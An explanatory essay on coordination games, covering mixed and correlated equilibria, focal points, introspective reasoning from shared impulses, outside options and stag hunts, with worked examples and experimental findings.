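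An equilibrium need not be the best plan for players with common payoffs, as the matching game shows. If both players independently choose A with probability p, each expects vp² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at the mixed equilibrium, where p is 1/(1 + v), so that equilibrium is the worst plan in which both players use the same probability. When v is 2, each player expects 0.67 from it, compared with 0.75 if both flip fair coins, 1 if both always choose B and 2 if both always choose A. Neither player can gain by changing their own probability alone, but both gain if they raise or lower it together by the same amount.

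### What the argument leaves open

The team argument proves that nobody will want to leave the best plan once everyone expects the others to follow it. An organiser who can choose the plan and assign the parts therefore needs only a way to find the best one. This is easy for two colleagues with two projects, but ten players with three options each have 59,049 combinations to compare.

Ana and Ben have no organiser. The match on B and the mixed equilibrium are still equilibria, and the argument gives neither player a reason to expect the match on A. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, distinguish individual rationality "in the extended sense" from collective rationality. A player is rational in the extended sense if she does her part in some joint plan that is best for both. A pair of strategies is collectively rational if the two together form such a plan.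 The extended sense already assumes more than rationality usually does, because it includes the belief that the other player will also aim at a good plan.

When v is above 1, matching on A is the only best plan, so two players who are rational in the extended sense both choose A. When v is 1, matching on A and matching on B are equally good. Ana may then choose A while Ben chooses B, and they earn nothing although each has reasoned correctly. Collective rationality would rule this out, but it is a property of the pair, and players who cannot talk cannot choose as a pair.

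### Players without common names

Correlation can still help players with identical interests if they cannot carry out the best plan on their own. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study players who may have no shared names for their options. Suppose v is 1 and Ana and Ben each have two unmarked buttons, one for each project. Neither knows whether their left buttons lead to the same project, so whatever rules they follow, they match half the time on a first try.

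Crawford and Haller express this by limiting players to "attainable" strategies. Players must treat options they cannot tell apart in the same way, and players in alike positions must use the same strategy. With two indistinguishable buttons, each player must press each button with probability 1/2. The best plan in the table is still an equilibrium, but the players have no shared description that would let them coordinate on it. If v is above 1 and both can see the payoffs, the difficulty disappears because they share the description "the better project".

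If Carla knew which project each of the four buttons led to, she could tell Ana and Ben to press buttons that lead to the same project, for example left for Ana and right for Ben. Their expected payoff would rise from 1/2 to 1. She would have to tell each player which button to press, since announcing "A" to both would help neither. Signals correlated in this way make up for the players' lack of a shared language, and the gain has nothing to do with fairness.

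Without Carla, the players can use their own history to coordinate if they play again and can see what happened. With two projects, Crawford and Haller have them choose at random until they match and then stay with that match. With three projects they can do better. If the first try fails, both players rule out the two projects they chose and pick the third.

| Tries | Chance of having matched, two projects | Chance of having matched, three projects |
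|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 88% | 100% |

The third project works as a meeting place that both players can identify. With only two projects, players who fail to match on the first try will match on the second only if one stays and the other switches. Because their positions are identical, they cannot settle who does which, so they have to guess again. A shared signal that picked who switches, such as a coin toss, would end the search on the second try.

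Goyal and Janssen doubt that rational players could count on staying matched, even after finding a match. With two projects, repeating the match forever is a best plan, but so is alternating between the projects. If Ana repeats while Ben alternates, they end up on different projects. Goyal and Janssen accept that the best plan is unique with three projects, because "switch" no longer identifies a particular project. With two, four, or six or more projects, there are several best plans.

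Goyal and Janssen add that even the rule "repeat what you did" requires a shared idea of what counts as the same action. Suppose Ana calls one action "top", and Ben's word "tottom" means top until today and bottom from tomorrow. If they match today and both resolve to do the same again, they will mismatch tomorrow, and each could accuse the other of changing. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need an existing convention to learn a new one.

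*An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence that people learn optimally when the task demands little thought and they have little information to distract them. Irrelevant information and more complicated tasks got in the way, and subjects did not always use the best strategy even when there was only one. So Crawford and Haller's plans are better read as the most that such players could achieve than as a forecast of what they will do.

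Private information about a player can also break the tie between staying and switching. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, considers a small chance that one player can make only one move. That player can pretend to be stuck even when free to choose, and the others will then adjust. Pretending helps when the players' interests agree, but in the repeated battle of the sexes it removes the pure equilibria and leaves the players worse off.

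Deciding which options count as indistinguishable is harder in larger games. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) find that Crawford and Haller's definition is sufficient for two-player matching games. They argue that, in general, one has to determine which options are alike and which players are alike together.

### A payoff that each player sees slightly wrong

Even if Ana and Ben share all the project names they need, they may fail to coordinate because they see the payoffs slightly differently. Jessica Taylor (2018) gives a simple case in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*. If both players choose B, each still gets 1, but if both choose A, each now gets u, which can be anything from 0 to 2. The players can agree on their decision rules in advance, but they cannot talk once u is settled. Each then sees a reading of u with a small, independent error of at most ε.

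The obvious rule is to choose A if the reading is above 1. It works well unless u is close to 1. If u is exactly 1, each player's reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so they choose different projects half the time and their expected payoff is 1/2. Any other cut-off has the same problem at a different value of u. The title refers to the ass in the philosophical puzzle that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer one.

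Taylor proves that no pair of rules avoids this if the players act independently given their readings. For any such pair, there is a value of u at which the players get at least 1/2 less than the best match, which pays the larger of 1 and u. A tiny change in the true payoff u barely changes the readings Ana might get, so the probability that she chooses A varies continuously with u. There are three possibilities.

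- If Ana chooses A with probability 1/2 or more when u is 0, the players expect at most 1/2 at that value, because A pays nothing. The best match pays 1.
- If she chooses A with probability 1/2 or less when u is 2, they expect at most 1.5, because at least half the time she chooses B, which pays 1 at most. The best match pays 2.
- Otherwise her probability starts below 1/2 at u = 0 and ends above 1/2 at u = 2, so it equals 1/2 somewhere in between. At that value Ben matches her exactly half the time, whatever he does, because his choice is independent of hers. They lose at least half of the best match, which is worth at least 1.

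More accurate readings do not help, since the proof works for any ε above zero. If the players saw u exactly, they could use the cut-off at 1 and never split, but the proof would still apply if their rules changed smoothly with u.

The players can fix this with a random number R between 0 and 1 that both see along with their readings. They use it to set a common cut-off, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 − √ε to 1 + √ε, and each chooses A if their own reading is above it. Because their readings differ by at most 2ε and the cut-off's range has length 2√ε, the cut-off falls between the two readings with probability at most √ε. When u is far from 1, both readings are on the same side of every possible cut-off, so the players always choose the better project together. When u is close to 1, they rarely choose different projects, and choosing the worse one together loses them little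 because the two are worth nearly the same.

Taylor shows that under this rule, with errors of up to ε, the players' expected payoff falls short of the best match by at most 2√ε + ε, whatever u is. The shortfall is at most 0.21 with errors of up to 0.01, and at most about 0.02 with errors of up to 0.0001. Without the shared number, the worst shortfall is at least 0.5 however small the errors are. Taylor extends the method to any game with common payoffs in which each player sees a slightly inaccurate version of the payoff table.

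### Whether they need the random number

Several readers replied to Taylor's post that players gain nothing from R if they know how likely each value of u is. Their payoff with a random cut-off is an average of their payoffs with each fixed cut-off, so some fixed cut-off does at least as well. By the same averaging argument, correlation brings no gain in the matching game.

The loss from a fixed cut-off can be very small. Suppose u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, ε is 0.05, and both players use a cut-off of 1. They can mismatch only when u is within 0.05 of 1, and then do so a third of the time on average, so they mismatch in about one game in 60. Their expected payoff is 1.23, compared with 1.25 if they always made the best match. Leslie Lamport's *Buridan’s Principle* (1984) similarly observes that asses rarely starve from indecision because the chance of one standing in exactly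 the wrong spot is so small.

Taylor acknowledged in the post that players with a prior, meaning probabilities for each value of u, need no randomness. The theorem instead concerns doing well at every value of u, and averaging over cut-offs helps with that. Each fixed cut-off does badly at a different value of u, so with a random cut-off no value is very bad on average. One reader asked why the players could not agree on R = 0.5 beforehand, and Taylor replied that they would then do badly at some value of u. A random R protects them only if whoever or whatever sets u cannot respond to it. Another reader concluded that any shared information hidden from an adversary would work as well, which is a fair description of the method and consistent with the theorem.

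Taylor gives two reasons to want the stronger guarantee: an opponent may be choosing u, or the situation may be too hard to model for anyone to trust a prior. Taylor compares this with Quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly picking one item and dividing the others into those that come before it and those that come after. A programmer with an accurate forecast of the lists can pick better items than random choice would give, but picking at random is simpler and works well on any list, including one arranged to make the program slow. Similarly, if Ana and Ben's forecast of u is roughly right, they lose one game in 60 by using a fixed cut-off, but an opponent who knew that cut-off could set u equal to it every time, and they would then mismatch in half their games.

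## Shared background as a source of correlation

Ana and Ben can hold correlated signals even if nobody sends them any. If they have worked in the same office for years, the project that seems the obvious choice to Ana will probably seem obvious to Ben too. She can therefore treat her first thought as evidence about his, much as she would treat a message from Carla.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place, and most chose Grand Central Station. He called such a choice a focal point, an outcome that stands out to everyone involved, often for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. He also asked 42 people to name heads or tails to try to match an unseen partner, and 36 said heads. Two people drawn from a large population with the same split would match with probability (36/42)² + (6/42)²,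 or about 0.76, the same rate as in the 1994 experiment by Mehta and others.

### When the players' payoffs differ slightly

Labels lose much of this power once the players prefer different matches. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that people often coordinated on a salient label when all payoffs were equal, but that even a tiny difference between the two players' payoffs caused widespread miscoordination. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) report in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* that in some of these games a difference of two per cent was enough to make people match less often than if they had chosen at random.

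A little reasoning about the other player can make people coordinate less often than chance. Suppose Ana would slightly rather match on A and Ben on B. If each expects the other to choose their own favourite, Ana chooses B and Ben chooses A, so they fail to match. If both think one step further and expect the other to give way, they choose their own favourites and fail again. Crawford and colleagues explain their results with a "level-k" theory, in which people take a limited number of such steps and use labels only to break ties.

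Isoni and colleagues think this goes too far, and cite two games from a 2017 study by Faillo and others. Each player chose one of three options and earned something only if the two choices matched. In the first game, the three matches paid the players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 8, and only 5.6 per cent of people chose the third. In the second game, the third match paid 9 and 9. It was the only equal split, and 69 per cent chose it, although it was neither player's best outcome and level-k theory implies that nobody who reasons at all would choose it.

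In their own experiment, Isoni and colleagues tested whether people would make better use of a cue if they did not know that their interests conflicted. Two players saw two discs on a grid and earned money only if they did not claim the same disc. Each player's home square was closer to a different disc, so an obvious solution was for each to take the closer one. Players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves did no better than players who knew that their interests conflicted. When neither player knew any values, the cue helped more, but less than it did when players knew that their interests did not conflict.

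Ana and Ben have no such conflict. If v rises slightly above 1, both have the same reason to prefer A, even though B may be the project that comes to mind first.

### From first impulse to settled choice

Kets and Sandroni model how players weigh a first impulse against the payoffs. In Ana and Ben's group, one of the two projects is salient, meaning most members think of it first. A and B are equally likely to be salient. Each member's private impulse favors the salient project with probability h, which is above 1/2, and otherwise favors the other project.

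A player who feels drawn to A cannot be sure that A is the salient project. She gives that probability h, and if she is right, the other player shares her impulse with probability h. With probability 1 − h she is wrong, and then he shares it with probability 1 − h. So two members of the group have the same impulse with probability

h² + (1 − h)².

This is 0.82 when h is 0.9. It has the same role as q did for Carla's recommendations, but it comes from the players' background.

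The players then reason in steps. Ana's first reaction is to act on her impulse. Next she supposes that Ben will act on his, estimates from her own impulse what his is likely to be, and picks her best reply. Then she realises that Ben will have reasoned in the same way, and picks her best reply to that. She goes on until a further step would not change her choice. If both players settle on a choice, their choices form an introspective equilibrium. Kets and Sandroni take the idea from psychologists who hold that people understand each other by starting with their own reaction and then correcting it.

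When v is 1, neither Ana nor Ben has a reason to abandon their first reaction at any step. If Ana feels drawn to A, Ben is more likely than not to feel the same, so A is her best reply if he follows his impulse. The same is true for him. When h is 0.9, they choose the same project 82 per cent of the time.

### How similar players can end up on the worse project

Suppose v is 2 and h is still 0.9. If Ana has an impulse to choose B, she expects a payoff of 0.82 from following it and 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 from choosing A, so she chooses B. Players with an impulse to choose A have even more reason to follow it. Everyone therefore follows their impulse, and the average payoff is 0.82 × 1.5 = 1.23.

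If h is 0.75, two players have the same impulse with probability 0.625. A player drawn to B expects 0.625 from following her impulse and 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 from choosing A, so she chooses A. The other player reasons the same way, so both choose A whatever their impulses, and the weaker correlation leaves them better off, with 2 each.

| h | Same impulse | Choice when v is 2 | Both on B | Mismatch | Average payoff |
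|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52% | Always A | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | Always A | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 68% | Follow impulse | 34% | 32% | 1.02 |
| 0.90 | 82% | Follow impulse | 41% | 18% | 1.23 |
| 1.00 | 100% | Follow impulse | 50% | 0% | 1.50 |

The change comes when h is about 0.79, where the chance of a shared impulse reaches v/(1 + v), the threshold for obeying a recommendation of B. Above that point, a stronger shared background reduces mismatches, but the players also choose the worse project together more often.

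This prediction fits poorly with the Hi-Lo experiments, in which virtually everyone chose the better option. If h were 0.9 in those games, half the players would have chosen the worse one. Perhaps nothing about the options made people's first thoughts agree strongly enough for this to happen. Or the higher payoff may itself shape the first thought, whereas the model makes both projects equally likely to be salient. Kets and colleagues let impulses vary with payoffs and show that a small enough shift leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but a large one could stop similar players from settling on B.

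A better test attaches the salient label to the match that pays less. Bodoff (2020) studied games with this kind of conflict between salience and payoff in *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, and concluded that focal points are powerful.

### Pairs from different backgrounds

In Kets and Sandroni (2015), *Challenging Conformity*, a manager decides whether to build teams from one background or two. Players know their partner's group. Suppose h is 0.9 in both groups, but the same project is salient in both only 55 per cent of the time. Two people from the same group then share an impulse with probability 0.82, and two from different groups with probability 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.18, or about 0.53.

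When v is 1, pairs from the same group do better than mixed pairs because they match 82 per cent of the time rather than 53 per cent. When v is 2, mixed pairs do better. Each player's impulse is such a weak guide to the other's that both choose A regardless and earn 2, while pairs from the same group follow their impulses and earn 1.23 on average. In general, players abandon an impulse to choose B when v is greater than Q/(1 − Q), where Q is the chance that the two share an impulse. This threshold is 1.14 for mixed pairs and 4.56 for pairs from the same group.

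Kets and Sandroni show that a manager who must choose teams before learning the payoffs should choose homogeneous ones if the options are likely to stay about equally good, and diverse ones if one option is likely to become much better. They cite a study of 15 years of data on large American companies, in which diversity was associated with better performance in firms that focused on innovation. This finding fits their theory, but it also fits the more familiar theory that people from different backgrounds bring different skills.

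In the later model, players face a whole population, and an even mix is not always best. With the same two groups and v equal to 2, if each person meets someone at random without knowing that person's group, the outcome depends on the size of the smaller group.

- If the groups are equal in size, each player shares an impulse with the person they meet about 68 per cent of the time. This is just above two thirds, so everyone follows their impulse.
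- If the smaller group is 20 per cent of the population, its members share an impulse with the person they meet only 59 per cent of the time, so they all choose A. A member of the larger group who feels drawn to B now expects to meet someone choosing A with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 0.34. That is just over one third, so the larger group moves to A as well.
- If the smaller group is 10 per cent, its members still choose A, but they are too few to change what the larger group does.

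Language models also differ from people in background. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that the models often match people at coordinating without communication, but do not have the same focal points as people where these depend on culture or a shared sense of numbers.

### Choosing whom to meet

People who match more easily with people like themselves have a reason to seek them out. Economists and sociologists call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily, and most economic models assume that people prefer it. *A belief-based theory of homophily* (Kets and Sandroni, 2015) assumes no such preference. People first choose a project, such as a hobby, an occupation or a neighbourhood, and then play a coordination game with someone who chose the same one. These first choices are called clubs here to avoid confusion with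 projects A and B.

There are two groups of equal size and two clubs. After joining a club, each person meets a random member of it, and they play the matching game with the same prize for a match on either project. Two people from the same group share an impulse with probability 0.82, say, and two people from different groups with probability 1/2. Everyone follows their impulse, so someone who meets a member of their own group is more likely to win the prize. Each person also gets a random amount of enjoyment, between 0 and 1, from the club itself. Each group leans slightly towards a different club, which 55 per cent of its members would enjoy more.

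At the first step of reasoning, everyone picks the club they would enjoy more. Each club then draws 55 per cent of its members from one group and 45 per cent from the other. At the next step, people who barely preferred the club their group doesn't favour see that they are more likely to meet their own group in the one it does, and they switch. This makes the two clubs more different, which persuades others to switch. The process stops with 63 per cent of each group in its favoured club if the prize is worth 1, and 93 per cent if it is worth 2. If the prize is worth 3, the groups separate completely.

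Complete separation occurs when the advantage of meeting one's own group is at least as large as the most anyone could enjoy the other club. In this example the advantage is 0.32 times the prize and that maximum enjoyment is 0.9, so the prize has to be worth at least about 2.8. Kets and Sandroni note that the sorting also occurs when people can stay out of the game for a fixed payoff.

When the two matches always pay the same, people separate less than would be best for them collectively. Someone who joins their group's favoured club makes it easier for other members of the group to match there, but ignores this benefit when choosing. If one match may turn out to be far better than the other, people separate too much. In the extreme case where very large improvements are likely, the payoffs from matching are highest when a share 1/2 + 1/(8Q − 2) of each group is in its favoured club. With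 Q at 0.82, that is about 72 per cent, and the other 28 per cent are enough to draw the majority to the better match.

### How a higher payoff can leave players worse off

Kets and colleagues use the steps of reasoning to calculate the value of a coordination game, which is the payoff a player can expect before learning their own impulse. Raising a payoff can lower this value, because it also changes what people do.

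In the matching game with v equal to 2 and h equal to 0.75, both players choose A and earn 2. If the match on B pays 1.5 instead of 1, a player drawn to B expects 0.625 × 1.5 = 0.94 from following the impulse and still expects 0.75 from choosing A, so she follows it. Both players then act on impulse again. They match 62.5 per cent of the time and earn 1.75 on average when they do, so improving the worse project lowers their expected payoff from 2 to 1.09.

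A subsidy for investment can do similar damage by replacing coordination failure with miscoordination. Suppose two firms each gain 1 if both invest and nothing if neither does. If only one invests, it loses 4 and the other loses 1. Each firm has an impulse to invest or to hold back, and h is again 0.75. A firm with an impulse to invest expects a payoff of 0.625 − 4 × 0.375 = −0.875 from investing. It loses only 0.625 on average by holding back, so neither firm invests. The government then pays a subsidy to any firm that invests.

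| Subsidy | What the firms do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither invests | 0 |
| 0.5 | Follow impulse | −0.375 |
| 2 | Both invest | 3 |

With a subsidy of 0.5, each firm invests only if it has an impulse to. Three times in eight, only one firm invests, and the losses from these mismatches exceed the combined gains from joint investment and the subsidy. In this example, any subsidy between 0.25 and 1.25 leaves the firms worse off than no subsidy. With a subsidy above 1.75, both firms invest whatever their impulses.

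The damage depends on the payoffs when only one firm invests. Suppose instead that a lone investor loses 2/3 and the firm that holds back gains 2/3. As before, neither firm invests without a subsidy. But a subsidy of 0.1 is now enough to make them follow their impulses, which raises their average payoff from 0 to 0.36. Kets and colleagues find a similar benefit when firms try to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. If conditions improve just enough for firms to collude some of the time, they earn more on average than if they never colluded, even though some attempts fail.

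Kets and colleagues also consider impulses that depend on people's past actions. Partial investment can then persist, so a subsidy that persuades some people to invest may not lead to more investment later.

### Impulses compared with recommendations

Kets and Sandroni prove that every introspective equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Once the players have settled on their choices, each choice is a best reply to what the other player is likely to do, just as obeying Carla was. The two concepts differ in how the players arrive at those choices.

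In a correlated equilibrium, players do what their signals recommend, and each expects the other to do so from the start. An introspective player starts with the cruder expectation that the other will act on impulse, corrects it by reasoning, and may end up acting against their own impulse. At h = 0.75, for example, a player with an impulse to choose B ends up choosing A.

The starting point also determines which equilibrium the players reach. When v is 2 and h is 0.9, always choosing A and following impulses are both correlated equilibria, and the definition of correlated equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. The players' reasoning leads them to follow their impulses, but only because it starts from impulses that favour each project half the time. If each player began by expecting the other to choose A, both would choose A, and further reasoning would not change their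 choices. So in this model, predicting which equilibrium rational players choose requires knowing what people think of first, which is a question for psychologists.

Both approaches assume that the players know how closely their signals agree. This can hold when Carla announces q, but nobody tells two people how alike their first thoughts are.

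## A safe third choice beside the two projects

Ana and Ben have so far had to work on A or B. Suppose each can instead spend the month on a small task of their own, which pays s whatever the other does. This is an outside option. Both players know what it is worth, and each decides whether to take it at the same moment as choosing a project. (An option offered before the projects are chosen works differently, because turning it down can tell the other player something.)

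| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses A** | v, v | 0, 0 | 0, s |
| **Ana chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, s |
| **Ana stays out** | s, 0 | s, 0 | s, s |

The option is safe only for the person who takes it. If Ben stays out while Ana works on A, he gets s and she gets nothing, as she would if he had chosen B.

### Seven equilibria or five

Suppose a match pays v = 1 and the safe option pays s, where s is between 0 and 1. Matching on either project is still an equilibrium, since a player who leaves a match gets at most s instead of 1. Both players staying out is also an equilibrium, because a player who joins a project alone gets 0 instead of s.

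The other equilibria are mixed. A player who randomises between a project and staying out must expect a payoff of s from each, so the other player must choose that project with probability s.

| How each player chooses | Expected payoff | Exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | s is below 1 |
| Always B | 1 | s is below 1 |
| Always stay out | s | s is above 0 |
| A with probability s, otherwise stay out | s | s is below 1 |
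| B with probability s, otherwise stay out | s | s is below 1 |
| A or B with probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | s is at most 1/2 |
| A with probability s, B with probability s, otherwise stay out | s | s is below 1/2 |

The game has seven equilibria when s is below 1/2 and five when s is between 1/2 and 1. Two mixed equilibria disappear above 1/2. Mixing between the two projects gives an expected payoff of only 1/2, so either player would rather stay out, and mixing among all three options would require probabilities that add up to more than 1.

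No equilibrium can give a player an expected payoff below s, because that player could stay out and get s instead. An option worth 0.7 therefore removes the equilibrium in which Ana and Ben each flip a coin and mismatch half the time. But it also creates a coordination failure, an equilibrium in which both stay out and get 0.7 even though both would get 1 by matching.

Adding a safe option can raise or lower the lowest equilibrium payoff, depending on the option's value. The lowest payoff is 0.5 without the option, 0.7 with an option worth 0.7, and 0.3 with one worth 0.3.

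The safe option does not prevent all wasted work either. With s at 0.7, in the equilibrium where both players mix between A and staying out, they meet on A 49 per cent of the time, both stay out 9 per cent of the time, and one works on A alone the remaining 42 per cent. This equilibrium also has the odd property of the original mixed one, since the better the safe option is, the more often the players join the project.

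### When the safe choice is better than project B

Now let v be 2 and s be 1.5. Project B pays at most 1, so staying out strictly dominates B, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. Ana will not choose B if she is rational. If she believes that Ben is rational too, she can rule out B for him as well, which leaves only four outcomes.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
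| **Ana chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Ana stays out** | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose A, and also for both to stay out. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses A with probability 0.75.

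The option prevents the players from getting stuck on B, where they earn 1, but they can now get stuck outside, where they earn 1.5. They still have to decide whether to join a project, though no longer which one.

For any v above 1, the game has seven equilibria if s is below v/(1 + v), the expected payoff from mixing between the projects. It has five if s is between v/(1 + v) and 1, and three if s is between 1 and v.

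### How confident a player must be to join

If Ana thinks Ben will choose A with probability p, she expects pv from A and s from staying out. She should join A only if p is at least s/v, which is 75 per cent in the example. Without the option to stay out, a probability of one third was enough for her to join A.

Risk dominance compares what a player loses by leaving each equilibrium alone. Leaving the match on A costs v − s, and leaving the outcome where both stay out costs s. Staying out therefore risk-dominates A when s is larger than v − s, which means that

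s > v/2.

The same test applies to B, whose value is 1, so staying out risk-dominates B when s is above 1/2. *Playing it Safe* (2023) describes the risk-dominant action as the best one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. For that player, a project with value v has an expected payoff of v/2.

In the original matching game, matching on A was both the better equilibrium and the less risky one. With an outside option worth more than v/2, matching on A still gives a higher payoff, but staying out is less risky.

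A player could also choose the action with the best worst-case payoff. That player would stay out for any s above zero, even 0.01. Devetag and Ortmann see this as a flaw in the rule and prefer risk dominance, which depends on the size of the safe payoff.

The payoffs here are utilities, so they already include the players' attitudes to risk. If they were sums of money, players who dislike risk would need more confidence to join. Suppose a match on A pays 2 dollars and staying out pays 0.90. A player who cares only about the average amount joins if the chance of a match is at least 45 per cent. A player whose utility is the square root of the money needs a chance of at least 67 per cent. *Playing it Safe* notes that if the equilibrium on the safe action is risk-dominant, it remains so as players become more risk-averse. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection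 in Coordination Games* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models of large populations that adjust their choices over time. Sufficiently risk-averse players settle on the safer equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-seeking ones settle on the equilibrium that pays more.

The test s > v/2 compares staying out with one project at a time. When there are two good projects, Ana also has to guess which one Ben will join. Suppose v is 1, s is 0.7, and she is 90 per cent sure that Ben will join a project and 75 per cent sure of guessing the right one if he does. Her chance of a match is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5 per cent, which is below the 70 per cent she needs, so she should stay out.

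### How closely signals must agree

With a safe choice available, Ana and Ben will follow their signals only if doing so gives them at least the safe payoff on average. Let v be 1 and let the two signals agree with probability q. If Ana's signal is A and she expects Ben to obey his, her expected payoff is q from obeying, 1 − q from choosing B, and s from staying out. Obeying is therefore an equilibrium only if q is at least 1/2 and at least s.

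If s is 0.3, the option makes no difference to this condition. If s is 0.7, the signals must agree at least 70 per cent of the time. Without the option, signals that agree 60 per cent of the time would raise the players' average payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. With the option, both players do better to ignore those signals and stay out. They then get 0.7 instead of 0.6, but they never match on a project.

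The same condition applies to first impulses. If Ana and Ben each feel drawn to the salient project with probability 0.8, they share an impulse 68 per cent of the time, which is slightly too low to make following it worthwhile. At 0.9, they share one 82 per cent of the time, which is enough. People from similar backgrounds might therefore join a project where strangers would stay out.

When v is above 1, q must be at least as large as both v/(1 + v) and s. If v is 2, the signals must agree at least two thirds of the time even without the safe option. A safe option worth 0.6 leaves that requirement unchanged, while one worth 0.9 raises it to 90 per cent.

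If s is above 1, no player will choose B, whatever signal they hear. Ana and Ben could still use the signals by choosing A when they hear A and staying out when they hear B. With v at 2, s at 1.5 and q at 0.8, a player who hears A expects 1.6 from choosing A, slightly more than the safe 1.5. A player who hears B expects only 0.4 from choosing A, so they stay out. Each player earns 1.55 on average, compared with 2 if both always chose A.

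### Experiments with a safe action

In experiments, people respond to the value of the safe action much as the confidence threshold implies, though less sharply. *Reference dependence, cooperation, and coordination in games* (Schneider and Leland, 2015) reports three stag hunts that differed in the payoff each player could guarantee by playing safe. The joint option paid 5 on average against a partner equally likely to choose either action, so a safe payoff of 2.10 was well below the risk-dominance threshold of 5 and one of 7.90 was well above it.

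| Player 1's safe payoff | Player 2's safe payoff | Most common outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 2.10 | Both choose the joint option | 94% |
| 7.90 | 7.90 | Both play safe | 42% |
| 7.90 | 2.10 | Player 1 plays safe, Player 2 does not | 51% |

When both players had a good safe action, each outcome except both playing safe occurred at most a quarter of the time. So at least a third of the time, one player chose the joint option and the other did not. In the third game, Player 2 could see that Player 1 had a good reason to play safe, yet about half the time Player 2 chose the joint option and Player 1 did not.

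Schneider and Leland explain these results with a rule that involves no beliefs about the other player. A player starts from the outcome where both play safe and leaves it if the gain from leaving together exceeds the loss from leaving alone. For Ana and Ben, the gain is v − s and the loss is s, so the rule gives the same answer as risk dominance. The rule also fits the third game, because each player applies it only to their own payoffs.

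*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) compared pairs of games that people played only once. In each pair, one version produced the behaviour theory predicts and the other did not. In one game, two players each chose an effort level from 110 to 170, and each received the lower of the two numbers minus a cost of c times their own number. The lowest effort is the safe choice because it guarantees a payoff of 110 × (1 − c). Any effort level that both players choose is an equilibrium, whether c is 0.1 or 0.9.

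Raising one's effort by a unit costs c and earns 1 if the partner does the same, so it is worthwhile only for a player who thinks the partner will do so with probability at least c. Most people chose efforts at or near 170 in the version where c was 0.1, and at or near 110 in the version where it was 0.9.

Devetag and Ortmann report that in the 1992 experiment that offered a choice between a certain 800 and a risky 1,000, coordination failure remained significant when only one player could send a message. They also point out that participants changed partners between rounds, which makes failure more likely than among people who keep playing together.

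### An option that nobody should take

In standard theory, adding a third action should make no difference if it is worse than one of the original two whatever the other player does, because rational players never take it and never expect each other to. In laboratory experiments, adding such an action sometimes changes how people choose between the original two, but the effect depends on the design.

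*Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1990) provides the classic experimental evidence. Its games had two equilibria, one better for both players than the other, and a third, cooperative action that was dominated by another action. In some versions, two players who both took the cooperative action would have earned more than in either equilibrium. Few players took it, and the outcomes were almost always equilibria. But changing what a player earned against someone who took the cooperative action changed which equilibrium people reached, even though the payoffs among the other two actions stayed the same.

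*Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), an earlier version of the study, suggests that players start by giving some probability to the other player being cooperative, even though cooperation is dominated. Even a small probability can change a player's choice. Suppose again that v is 2 and s is 1.5, but there is also a dominated action C. Ana thinks Ben will choose A with probability 0.7, stay out with probability 0.2 and choose C with probability 0.1. If A pays her nothing against C, she expects 1.4 from A and stays out. If A pays her 2 against C, she expects 1.6 and joins.

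Goeree and Holt found the same kind of effect with a safe option that only one player had. As *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) sets out the payoffs, a match on one project paid each player 9, a match on the other paid 18, and the second player could take a certain 4 instead. That player should never take it, since a coin flip between the projects earns at least 4.5 on average whatever the first player does. (Ana and Ben's option is different, because both have it and staying out is the best reply to someone who stays out.)

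The experimenters then varied what the first player earned by choosing the lower-paying project if the second player took the safe 4. First players chose the lower-paying project more often when this amount was 40 than when it was 0. They may have had some reason to, because with 40 the lower-paying project has the higher expected payoff if the chance of the safe choice is slightly above 10 per cent and the second player is otherwise equally likely to choose either project. If the second player would otherwise certainly choose the better project, the chance has to be above about 31 per cent.

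*The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* explains the shift by regret, the payoff a player could miss by choosing wrongly. The first player can miss at most 18 by choosing the lower-paying project in either version. By choosing the higher-paying project, the player can miss at most 9 in the first version but 40 in the second, so the project with the smaller maximum regret changes from the higher-paying one to the lower-paying one.

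A classroom experiment gives more mixed results. In *An experiment on coordination in a modified stag hunt game*, Guarnieri, Luzzati and Marchetti (2019) gave students a safe choice that paid 4 and a risky one that paid 7 if the partner also took it and 1 otherwise. In some rounds they added a third action that was always worse than the safe one. One group played the two-action game before the three-action game, and another played them in the opposite order.

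| Group | Risky choice in first round | Risky choice in second round |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, then three | 77 of 206 (37%) | 39 of 206 (19%) |
| Three actions, then two | 71 of 162 (44%) | 88 of 162 (54%) |

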